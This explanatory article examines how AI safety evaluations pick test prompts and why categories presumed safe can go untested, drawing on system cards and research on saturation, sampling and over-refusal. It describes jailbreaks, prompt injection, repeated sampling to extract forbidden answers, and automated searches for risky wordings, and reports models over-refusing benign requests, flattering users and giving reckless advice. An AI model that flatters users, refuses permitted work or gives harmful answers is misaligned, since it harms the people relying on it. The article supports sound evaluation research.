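# AI safety evaluations that test only contested prompts and skip the categories presumed safe

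## How safety evaluations choose their test prompts

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model responds in ways that its developer or an outside examiner considers harmful. Companies such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) run dozens of these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. The tests include requests for help with weapons, fraud, hate speech and self-harm.

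Evaluators can't test a model on every possible prompt (the text or other input that a user gives the model), so they have to choose which ones to include. Since at least 2025, developers have increasingly chosen hard cases. They tend to drop prompts that one generation of models handled without trouble, because these reveal little about the next generation. They keep the prompts that models handled poorly and add more like them. This makes comparisons between models informative, but it also means that outsiders can find no current scores for a growing set of prompts that evaluators treat as settled.

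### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluators may write test prompts by hand, generate them with another model or take them from real conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used a main set of about 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics from its usage policy.

The evaluators then run the model on each prompt and collect its responses. Because a language model draws its words from a probability distribution, the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next, so a careful evaluator runs each prompt more than once. In its tests of longer conversations, Anthropic ran each of 98 test cases ten times, with Claude itself playing the user.

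A grader, either a person or a model, then decides whether each response is a failure. The grader is usually a model because there are thousands of responses to read, and the choice of model affects the score. When Anthropic switched to a newer grader for the Claude Opus 4.8 card, it found that the old one's scores had clustered at the extremes. With the new grader, moderate violations that may earlier have passed as harmless counted against the model being tested.

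Last, the evaluators calculate the pass rate, which is 1 − k/n if the model fails on k of n graded responses. A pass rate of 95% means that the model passed on 95% of the test prompts, under this grader. Its pass rate on the prompts users send may differ, depending on how the evaluators picked the test prompts.

### Contested, difficult, adversarial and ordinary prompts

Evaluators pick prompts for several different reasons, and the word "hard" blurs them.

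A contested prompt lies near the border of what a model should answer, where policies or human raters disagree on the right response. For example, Anthropic asked two of its models how a managing agency should set out content rights in contracts with people new to modeling. The question could be routine talent business or a step towards trafficking. Claude Opus 4.6 answered with general contract law, while Claude Opus 4.5 objected to the framing and asked for context. Anthropic preferred the second response, although it found neither overtly harmful.

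Evaluations include difficult prompts because earlier models failed on them or on similar prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a set of conversations in which the user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models had not handled well. Such conversations can be difficult without being contested, since hardly anyone disputes that a chatbot should not reinforce a delusion. They are also not adversarial, because the user is not trying to trick anyone.

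An adversarial prompt is one that someone wrote to make a model fail. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a forbidden request wrapped in text meant to get around the model's training, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. If the underlying request is for help with a violent crime, the right response is not contested. An attack that has never worked on any model is still adversarial, but it isn't difficult in the sense used here. Jailbreaks that once worked can also stop working. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's reasoning model passes between 99.5% and 99.9% of a test made from known jailbreaks.

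An ordinary prompt is typical of everyday use and shows no sign of harmful intent. Examples include a request to scale a recipe from four people to six and a request for an opinion on a business plan. Ordinary prompts can become difficult ones. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users. After that, evaluators had reason to include plain requests for feedback in their tests.

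### Saturation and the price of a prompt

A test reaches saturation when models score so close to perfect on it that it no longer separates them. The trouble is statistical. Suppose that an old model fails on 0.4% of a test's prompts and its successor on 0.3%, an improvement of a quarter. On 1,000 prompts the evaluator should expect four failures from the old model and three from the new one, and luck can easily reverse the order. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model must answer roughly

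n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Here that comes to about 55,000 prompts per model. Now let the evaluator collect prompts on which both models fail a hundred times as often, at 40% and 30%. The relative improvement is the same, and about 350 prompts are enough to see it.

Each prompt requires running the model and the grader, and sometimes takes a human reader's time. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one will therefore rightly choose difficult prompts.

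The alternative is to use a very large number of prompts, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. Its original tests had become saturated, so it generated 140,000 new prompts, half harmful and half benign. It rewrote harmful requests to make their intent less explicit and wrapped benign ones in elaborate justifications or academic framing. It then tested four Claude models on the new prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly, original set | The same, harder set | Benign requests refused, original set | The same, harder set |
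|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.18% | 0.68% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.28% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.40% | 0.09% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 98.62% | 0.26% | 6.01% |

The rewriting hardly lowered any model's score on harmful requests. The set was large enough that a gap of a tenth of a point between the two Opus models was statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers read the responses and found no meaningful difference in safety.

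On the original set of benign prompts, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models, about one prompt in 1,100. On the harder benign set it had the highest, about one in twelve, because it tended to treat a long back story as a sign of deceit. For example, it refused a supposed medical student who asked for the common symptoms of chemical exposure. The harder set was in English only and left out a category on explosives, but Sonnet 4.5 had refused just 0.04% of the original benign prompts in English. An evaluator who had considered benign requests settled for this model would have been wrong about those with a long preamble.

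### Retiring a saturated test, or keeping it

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing results from its standard disallowed-content evaluation, a set of requests for hateful material, illicit advice and the like. The evaluation had featured in earlier system cards, but recent models passed it almost perfectly. OpenAI called the set "relatively saturated" and wrote that it no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes. OpenAI replaced it with Production Benchmarks, a more challenging set of longer conversations in several languages.

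OpenAI has changed its description of this new set. In August 2025 it called the conversations "representative of production data", meaning data from real use. In the GPT-5.1 card that November, it described them as representative of *challenging examples* from production data and reported them in place of its earlier evaluations, which it now called Standard. It added that it had built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. The later description is the safer guide to interpreting the scores. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini model passed only 72.4% of the new benchmark for threatening hate speech in the GPT-5 card, but this does not mean that more than a quarter of such exchanges in real use went wrong.

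OpenAI repeated the description and the warning for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from that September, still attached similar warnings to the tests for users under 18 and to the fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of prompt injection, explaining that recent models had saturated them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or email. The remaining tests are nearing saturation too. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and scored 99.99% on a companion test that OpenAI already describes as saturated.

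When OpenAI retired the standard set, it announced only that it would stop publishing the results, and it may well still run the test privately. It also monitors the same categories after launch and has a deployment simulation for studying a model's behaviour in everyday use. But the Production Benchmarks in the Astra card don't show how the model does on the plain requests that GPT-5 and its predecessors passed.

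Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its single-turn tests, in which the model answers one isolated prompt, were "nearly saturated", but it kept running them because they still help to catch clear regressions, where a new model does worse than the last. Seven months later they caught one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5. Most of the gap to Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, where the new model would refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details.

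These figures are for the bare model. With the instructions that Anthropic gives it on the claude.ai website, the rate was 99.53%. Anthropic also grades severely on purpose, and many of the responses it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use. September's 94.67% is not directly comparable with February's 99.64%, because the stricter grader was introduced and Anthropic revised the prompts in between. The comparison with the other models in the September card is more reliable, and it shows that a test can stop being saturated. This can happen because a later model does worse or because a better grader detects more failures. If Anthropic had retired the test in February, it would have needed another test to find the drop.

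### What counts as a failure on a benign prompt

Both companies test benign prompts as well as harmful ones, but this does not close the gap because of which prompts they use and what they count.

The benign prompts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 are requests that are "sensitive in subject matter but appropriate to answer", and they cover the same 16 policy areas as the harmful set. A question about how psychologists measure unconscious bias would qualify, but an ordinary request, such as a question about a recipe, would not. Anthropic uses the benign set to measure the over-refusal rate, the share of prompts with which the model declined to engage. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic called over-refusal "the inverse failure mode". Fable 5.1 reached a rate of 0% without a system prompt. OpenAI likewise plots the safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on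 legitimate ones.

The design goes back at least to XSTest, a test suite that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. Models at the time often refused harmless questions because of a single alarming word, and XSTest was built to measure this. It has 250 safe prompts, including one that asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Graders sort each response into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Full compliance is the right result for a safe prompt, whatever the answer contains, so a response that explained how to stop the program but gave a command that wiped the user's disk would still count as full compliance.

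Put together, the two kinds of score treat the possible outcomes like this:

| | Model refuses | Model gives a harmless answer | Model gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | pass | pass | failure |
| Benign request | failure | pass | pass |

A harmful answer to a benign request, the bottom right-hand cell, is surely a safety failure, but the over-refusal rate doesn't count it. This hardly matters for Röttger and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether models refused too much, but it does matter when a reader takes a low refusal rate as evidence that the model is safe on benign prompts. The emphasis on refusals has also spread to outside commentary. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the AI blogger thezvi judged Anthropic's harmful-request test saturated at 99.78% and called the benign refusal rate "the real test" now.

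In the same cards, Anthropic also looks for bad answers to innocent questions, using tests of factual accuracy and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Those tests use different prompts, and the over-refusal rate still does not measure harm.

Evaluators presume many categories of input safe and count them as passing without testing the current model on them. Some of these categories passed tests, since retired, that used an older model and an older grader. Others were scored only for refusals, never for harmful answers, because nobody expected any. The published scores come from other prompts, mostly chosen for their difficulty, so it is unclear what anyone can conclude from them about the presumed-safe categories.

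## Why categories are presumed safe, and how the reasons can fail

Evaluators who stop testing a category usually have some evidence that it is safe. Several earlier models may have passed, or the current model may have refused requests of that kind or handled much harder prompts. Each piece of evidence supports the conclusion only under an assumption, which developers rarely write down.

| What the evaluator has seen | What the evaluator must assume | What the evaluator concludes |
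|---|---|---|
| Earlier models passed the tests in this category | The new model has kept whatever made them pass | The new model would pass too |
| The model refused a harmful request | It would respond the same way every time | The model refuses that request |
| The model passes hard prompts | It fails less often on prompts that people consider easier | The model passes easy prompts |

These rules of thumb are sensible, and they have more support than the belief that a harmless topic always gets a harmless answer, which evaluators tend to hold without having tested anything. But an evaluator who skips a test because of one of these rules loses the easiest way to find out that the rule is wrong.

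### Earlier models passed, so the new one will

There are good reasons for this inference. A developer can reuse the training data and safety methods that worked for the last release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, describes the model's safety approach as similar to that of earlier models in the series. Training that taught the last model to refuse a request for a forged prescription will probably teach the next one to refuse it too. If it doesn't, monitoring after launch may reveal the problem in time to adjust the safeguards.

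The amount of evidence is easy to overrate, though. Passing 10,000 prompts is excellent evidence about the model tested, but a claim about its successor depends on how many times one model has followed another without trouble, and that number is small. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate. If n models in a row have passed and the evaluator knows nothing else, the chance that the next one passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five models that is 6/7, or about 86%. A developer does know other things, such as how much of the training it has changed, so the real odds are probably better. They would need to be much better before anyone could safely skip dozens of categories. Even if the next model has a 99% chance of passing in each of 50 categories, its chance of passing in all of them is only about 60%, assuming the categories are independent.

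OpenAI's results for its Instant models, which reason little before answering, show how such a record can turn out. The table gives the percentage of difficult test conversations in which each model avoided disallowed output. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, which followed it in May 2026.

| Disallowed output | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
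|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3* |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

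GPT-5.3 Instant had the best gore score of the four models, and its successor had the worst. The failure rate on gore more than doubled, from 13.3% to 29.7%, and the failure rate on sexual content rose from 14.3% to 19.4%. These worse results are visible only because OpenAI was still testing both categories. If it had stopped testing gore after GPT-5.3 Instant, when the score had just risen by ten points, the next system card would not have shown the largest drop in the table.

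Users may have noticed little of this, because OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI uses a separate measure to keep graphic erotica from users, and adds further protections for people it believes are under 18. Its gore policy covers only gratuitously gory content. Help with actual violence is scored in a separate category, where the score rose slightly.

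These categories weren't settled either, since a test isn't saturated at 86.7%. The figures show that a successor can do worse on the same difficult conversations. OpenAI no longer reports results on plain requests for gore, so we can't tell from these figures whether the successor also did worse on those.

The extremism scores come closer to the case of a settled category, because GPT-5.3 Instant had a perfect record there. Its successor passed 94.3%, and OpenAI classed the two models as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. The company used an exact McNemar test, which looks only at the conversations where one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally good, each of these is as likely to favour one model as the other. When all b of them favour the old model, the probability of a split at least that lopsided in either direction is

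2 × (1/2)^b.

The published extremism scores could have come from a test of just 53 conversations, with one response to each, in which the old model never failed and the new one failed three times. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. A test of that size can't show whether the new model was no worse than the old one or a good deal worse.

Comparing each model only with the one before can also miss a slow decline, because each drop can be too small to fail the check. In the last row of the table, the score for sexual content involving minors fell with every release, and the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19.0% over the whole series, but the latest drop was too small to count as significant. An evaluator will notice this kind of decline only by looking further back.

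Four tests with images in the prompt were closer to saturation. GPT-5.3 Instant had passed 98.7% to 100% of each, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.8 to 1.8 points lower on all four, regressions that OpenAI considered minor and of low statistical significance. Results from real users were also somewhat reassuring. In simulated conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable responses had fallen from 99.5% to 96.3%, but when OpenAI tried the model online, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm. It planned to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

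Training a model for one purpose can alter its behaviour elsewhere, which is one possible reason a new model would lose something the old one had. Researchers have studied this mostly through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of general-purpose questions and answers. Each dataset had 14,624 examples, and the versions used left out anything related to safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions from a published benchmark. In every case the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original did.

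To find out why fine-tuning had made the Llama model more harmful, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own answers to the training questions. The resulting model was far less harmful than the one fine-tuned on human answers, which suggests that the new content in the human answers caused most of the harm. Earlier research that they review found that the most damaging harmless examples were those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. A developer screening its training data for dangerous material would have no reason to remove these examples.

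Chance also affected how the models behaved. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that governs details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through one of the datasets, the resulting copies of Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe instructions. This weakens the assumption that a new model will behave like the last one because the developer made it the same way.

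When they fine-tuned the closed model GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, however, it fulfilled fewer unsafe instructions than before. They suspect that OpenAI had built protections into the service, whose log recorded a safety evaluation. A large developer preparing a new release also repeats its safety training and can correct what it finds, so the results for the two small models are a poor guide to how often releases get worse. The results are still relevant to presumed-safe categories, because harmless changes to a model's training can weaken its refusals on subjects that the new data never mention, and a developer can correct the loss only where it tests.

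### The model refused this request, so it refuses it

When people report that a model refuses to write a phishing email, they usually mean that it refused when they asked. Going from "refused" to "refuses" is an inference that is easy to miss. It assumes that the model's response depends only on the request, but chance also affects the response.

One response per request is enough for some purposes. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next word or part of a word, so the same request gets the same answer, at least in principle. One response per request also works well for estimating an average over a whole category. With 1,000 responses in total, 1,000 different requests give a more precise average than 100 requests with ten responses each, because responses vary more between requests than between repeats of the same request. But a single sampled response is unreliable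 evidence about an individual request, and greedy responses are an unreliable guide to what a chatbot will do when it samples.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how large the difference can be. They took 313 harmful requests, none containing a jailbreak, from StrongREJECT, a published benchmark. One asks for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. Each of five small open models gave one greedy response to each request, then 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0, where a model draws each word with the probability it has assigned to that word. Another model graded the responses on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful.

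| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful response to roughly 230 of them. An evaluator who saw only the greedy results could reasonably have classed 308 of the requests as ones the model refuses.

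The 74.0% is not a failure rate. If a request gets a harmful response with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 10,000 attempts, a request that fails once in 10,000 times on average still has a 63% chance of being counted, and one that fails once in 1,000 times is almost certain to be. In the column, a request that failed once counts the same as one that failed 9,000 times. If each of the 230 or so requests had failed only once, Llama-3.1-8B would have given one harmful response in about 13,500. The true rate could be far higher, but it can't be worked out from the 74.0%.

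The greedy column counts only one response per request, so it is not a failure rate either. If a model starts its answer to a request with a refusal 70% of the time and complies the other 30%, greedy decoding picks the refusal and the request counts as perfectly safe. This also affects comparisons between models. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to no more requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but Angell and colleagues found that the order changed when they sampled 1,000 responses per request. A buyer who relied on the single responses could well have picked the less safe model, at least for a product that gets the same requests repeatedly.

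Grading errors matter more when there are so many responses. A grader that wrongly marked one safe response in 10,000 as unsafe would flag 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. If the grader made such mistakes about equally often on all five models, they can't be the main explanation for the results here. Olmo-3-7B had flagged responses on only 17.9% of requests, so the false alarm rate is at most about one in 50,000. Errors at that rate would account for at most 18 percentage points of any other model's result. Still, the grader may have wrongly flagged some of the requests in the right-hand column, especially for Phi-4 and Olmo.

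All five models are small, and Angell and colleagues tested them without the filters that companies put around the larger models they sell access to. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for Claude or ChatGPT. The same arithmetic applies, though, because these products also sample their words. Anthropic ran each of its longer test conversations ten times, which is more than most evaluators do, but if a conversation goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, ten runs have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

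Whether such rare failures matter depends on who is asking and how often. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, and so produces one harmful response a day on average. A developer might accept that rate for most kinds of bad advice. But someone determined to get a forbidden answer can send the same request repeatedly. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a hundred attempts give them nearly a 10% chance of success without any jailbreak, and a short program can automate the attempts. They can also reword the request, which Angell and colleagues found may change the probability a great deal.

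### The model passes hard cases, so it passes easy ones

Evaluators who test only difficult prompts can argue that a model that handles those will also handle easier ones, just as a bridge that carries a lorry will carry a bicycle. On this reasoning, a model that recognises a request for explosives disguised as a chemistry lesson will surely recognise the same request in plain words. This is the most attractive of the three arguments because it makes the skipped tests look like a waste of money.

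The argument about the bridge works because weight is a single quantity. Engineers know which of two vehicles is heavier, and they know that a heavier one puts more strain on the bridge. The corresponding argument for a model needs two things. Failure must rise with difficulty, and the evaluator's ranking of difficulty must match the model's. Write f(x) for the probability that the model fails on prompt x, and h(x) for how hard the evaluator thinks x is. The inference holds for every pair of prompts x and y if

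h(x) ≤ h(y) implies f(x) ≤ f(y).

An evaluator who only wants to know about averages can make a weaker assumption, that the model fails less often on the easy prompts as a group than on the hard ones as a group. A few easy prompts can still cause more failures than some hard ones. This assumption is much more plausible, but it allows the model to fail very often on a small cluster of easy prompts, as long as it fails rarely enough on the rest.

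OpenAI relied on a numerical version of the inference when it tested GPT-5.5 Instant for bias. A user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, then asks for something such as a fairy tale. The grader looks for harmful stereotypes in how the responses to men's and women's names differ. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts on which an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias. It describes them as ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten before publishing it. GPT-5.5 Instant's published figure of 0.0101 therefore corresponds to about 0.10 on the test prompts.

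Dividing by ten may be a fair correction, and it is better than letting readers mistake the raw figure for everyday performance. But it assumes that the gap between hard and normal prompts is the same for every model. If a developer trains a new model to halve its bias on the hard prompts without changing its responses to normal ones, the published figure will halve even though everyday bias hasn't changed.

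Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined how well people's ideas of difficulty match the questions models get wrong, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. For each question, they estimated the percentage of ordinary people who would get it wrong. They also put every task in 15 different wordings so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

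Zhou and colleagues found good support for the weaker claim. In nearly every case, models gave fewer correct answers as the questions got harder for people. The evidence went against the stronger claim. The models still made mistakes on the easiest questions, and the study found no level of difficulty low enough to be safe, except for GPT-4 on easy science questions. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% correct at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. Someone who followed progress by looking at hard questions would have seen GPT-4 improve and might have assumed that the easy questions were no longer a problem.

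These models are long obsolete, and today's would answer most of the questions easily. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but anecdotes can't show how common the mistakes were. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence about current models, using a test made up of questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

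Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. Of these questions, 316 include an image and 228 are text only, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, under which a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. Under that standard, the same five models scored 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

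Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each question, will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower figure reflects the same occasional errors, measured for a user who needs every answer to be right, and doesn't reveal a further weakness. Weaker models dropped far more. One of them solved almost every family when a single success was enough, but only 18.6% of families when it had to be consistent.

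Kelly and colleagues contrast these errors with AI's recent achievements in mathematics, such as progress on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A person who could contribute to that problem would have no trouble with the coffee mugs, but in models the two abilities are largely separate. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Rojas reports that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Visual perception is the kind of skill an evaluator would consider too basic to check in a model that does research mathematics.

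Kelly and colleagues selected easy questions that were already known to be difficult for models, just as OpenAI selects difficult conversations. They began with widely shared social-media posts about silly mistakes by leading models, then wrote similar questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and the failure also had to look absurd to a human reader. The best models' error rates of 2% to 4% therefore can't be used to estimate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, which is presumably less often.

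The test still works as a counterexample despite that selection, because Kelly and colleagues could not have filled it with such questions if an evaluator's ranking had matched the models'. They also found their starting material on social media, so ordinary users had come across the mistakes first, after the models were already in use.

Humanity's First Exam measures competence rather than safety, but Anthropic's refusal tests showed a similar mismatch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the harder benign requests far more often than the original ones, as expected, while Opus 4.6 refused them less often. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 only on the harder set, and assumed it would refuse the original requests no more often, would have underestimated its refusal rate on those requests by a factor of 17.

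Some of the reversal may come from the other differences between the two sets, but a reader who saw only the score on the harder set would have had no way to tell. Long justifications and academic framing evidently made requests harder for one Claude model but not for another, so a difficulty ranking that fits one version may be wrong for the next.

Hard prompts are still probably the best single source of evidence about where a model will fail, and a model that does badly on them needs more work whatever its other scores. The inference from hard prompts to easy ones is weakest when the two call for different skills. For instance, recognizing a disguised request takes a different skill from giving sound advice to someone who asks openly.

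### How presumed-safe categories differ from "unknown unknowns"

All of these cases seem to be what machine-learning researchers call "unknown unknowns", inputs on which a model is confident and wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat because its training pictures did not represent the dogs it would be shown in use. Errors that a model makes with low confidence are "known unknowns", which are much easier to deal with because the low confidence serves as a warning.

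Confident errors are dangerous because of how people divide up the work of checking. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes an arrangement in which a person checks a photo only if the model has low confidence about whether it shows a cat. This saves much labour and catches many mistakes, but it misses a white dog that the model labels a cat with high confidence.

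Skipping a presumed-safe category also involves misplaced confidence, but the confidence is the evaluator's, whereas in the case of the white dog it was the model's. The model's own confidence in a skipped category may be high or low. Many of the harmful responses that Angell and colleagues collected came up only once in thousands of attempts, so the model had given them a very low probability. They were nearly the opposite of confident errors, yet an evaluator who relied on one refusal would have missed them. A model can also be confidently wrong about a subject that evaluators test every month.

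The two kinds of error can also coincide. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions that were too hard for them, whereas later models were more likely to give plausible wrong answers, which human supervisors frequently overlooked. If such a question also falls in a category that nobody tests, neither the model's behaviour nor the evaluator's records will give the user any reason to check the answer.

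*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes a game that paid people to find inputs a model got confidently wrong, with larger payments for bigger mistakes. Many of the errors that players found were systematic and close together, effectively forming a blind spot. Finding such errors takes ingenuity because the model's confidence doesn't indicate where to look. An evaluator who has stopped testing a category has an easier search, since they know exactly where to look and may still have the old prompts.

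## Harmful behaviour in response to ordinary prompts

When evaluators measure over-refusal, they count any answer to a benign request as a pass. This scoring assumes that a harmless request gets a harmless answer, which seems almost too obvious to test because the user hasn't asked for anything dangerous.

A model can do harm that nobody asked for. It may give wrong or reckless advice, or agree with a user who is mistaken or distressed. If it controls a computer, it may take actions the user didn't want. Leading models have done all of these things, but their frequency is much harder to establish because most published failure rates come from prompts that researchers searched for or reworded until the model failed.

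### Wrong and speculative advice

Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreaks*, sorted the risks of language models by whether the question is harmful and whether the answer is correct. Someone who jailbreaks a model wants a correct answer to a harmful question, because instructions that don't work are of little use. With a harmless question, a wrong answer can hurt people, especially if the model supports it with a persuasive explanation. Their example is a person who asks whether they can fly by holding an umbrella and is told that they can, because the umbrella provides lift.

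JailFlipBench is a benchmark built from 413 yes-or-no questions on 22 topics, such as health, machinery and weather. Each question had to look harmless and have a safe correct answer, but a wrong answer with a plausible explanation had to be able to cause serious harm. Every question has two forms, one where the dangerous answer is yes and one where it is no. Each form appears in eight styles, including slang, typing errors, Chinese and German, for a total of 6,608 questions.

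The table shows how often three models answered correctly when nobody was trying to mislead them.

| Style of question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 97.1% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Compact wording | 93.0% | 83.2% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Slang | 88.3% | 82.0% | 86.2% | 85.5% |

On average, the models got about one in 20 questions wrong in the original wording and about one in seven in slang. The facts at issue were the same, so the style alone tripled the error rate. An evaluator who writes test questions in tidy, complete sentences could easily miss this effect.

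These figures are fairly close to ordinary use, but they are not everyday failure rates. Zhou, Yang and Wang kept only questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, and most everyday questions carry less risk. They also used the original wording partly to check their answer key, so some of the 5% may reflect mistakes in the key. A wrong yes or no also causes harm only if the user believes it.

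The paper's most alarming figures come from a different experiment, in which the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. When the researchers asked for an incorrect but plausible answer, the accuracy of ten models ranged from 17.2% to 78.0%. When they added strict rules that identified the correct answer and forbade it, no model got more than 0.41% right. A model that answers wrongly in this experiment is following instructions, but someone could hide such instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't normally see, to mislead people who ask in good faith. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model misleads people when nobody has tampered with it.

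Advice can also be harmful when it contains no factual mistake. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "secondary risks" for new hazards that a model introduces when responding to innocent requests. In a "verbose response", the model does what the user asked and then adds needless, possibly harmful material. In "speculative advice", it guesses at something the user didn't say and makes an unsafe recommendation based on that guess. For example, a person who asks how to clean up a disk may get commands that delete files they need.

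To find such failures, Chen and colleagues wrote a search program called SecLens. It starts from example prompts that are known to produce unexpected behaviour. In each round it swaps clauses between prompts, replaces individual words, runs the new prompts through the model and keeps those with the highest scores. The score for a prompt x is

F(x) = R(x) + 0.2 T(x) − 0.1 D(x),

where R measures how risky the response was, T how well it completed the task, and D how suspicious the prompt looked to a detector. The program needs about 30 queries to the model for each prompt it produces.

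The table compares this search with random sampling for four of the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested on text. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that produced the risky behaviour.

| Model | Verbose response, random | Verbose response, SecLens | Speculative advice, random | Speculative advice, SecLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 67.5 | 15.8 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 13.2 | 58.4 | 10.5 | 50.7 |
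| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.3 | 69.4 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 25.5 | 75.8 | 23.8 | 67.5 |

The SecLens figures show that a risky wording usually exists and that a program can find it quickly, but not how many users would type it. The figures from random sampling are closer to everyday use, but Chen and colleagues included random sampling as a simple baseline for their search and did not draw the samples from real conversations. Their benchmark has 650 prompts, each written with a language model's help and matched to a particular risk.

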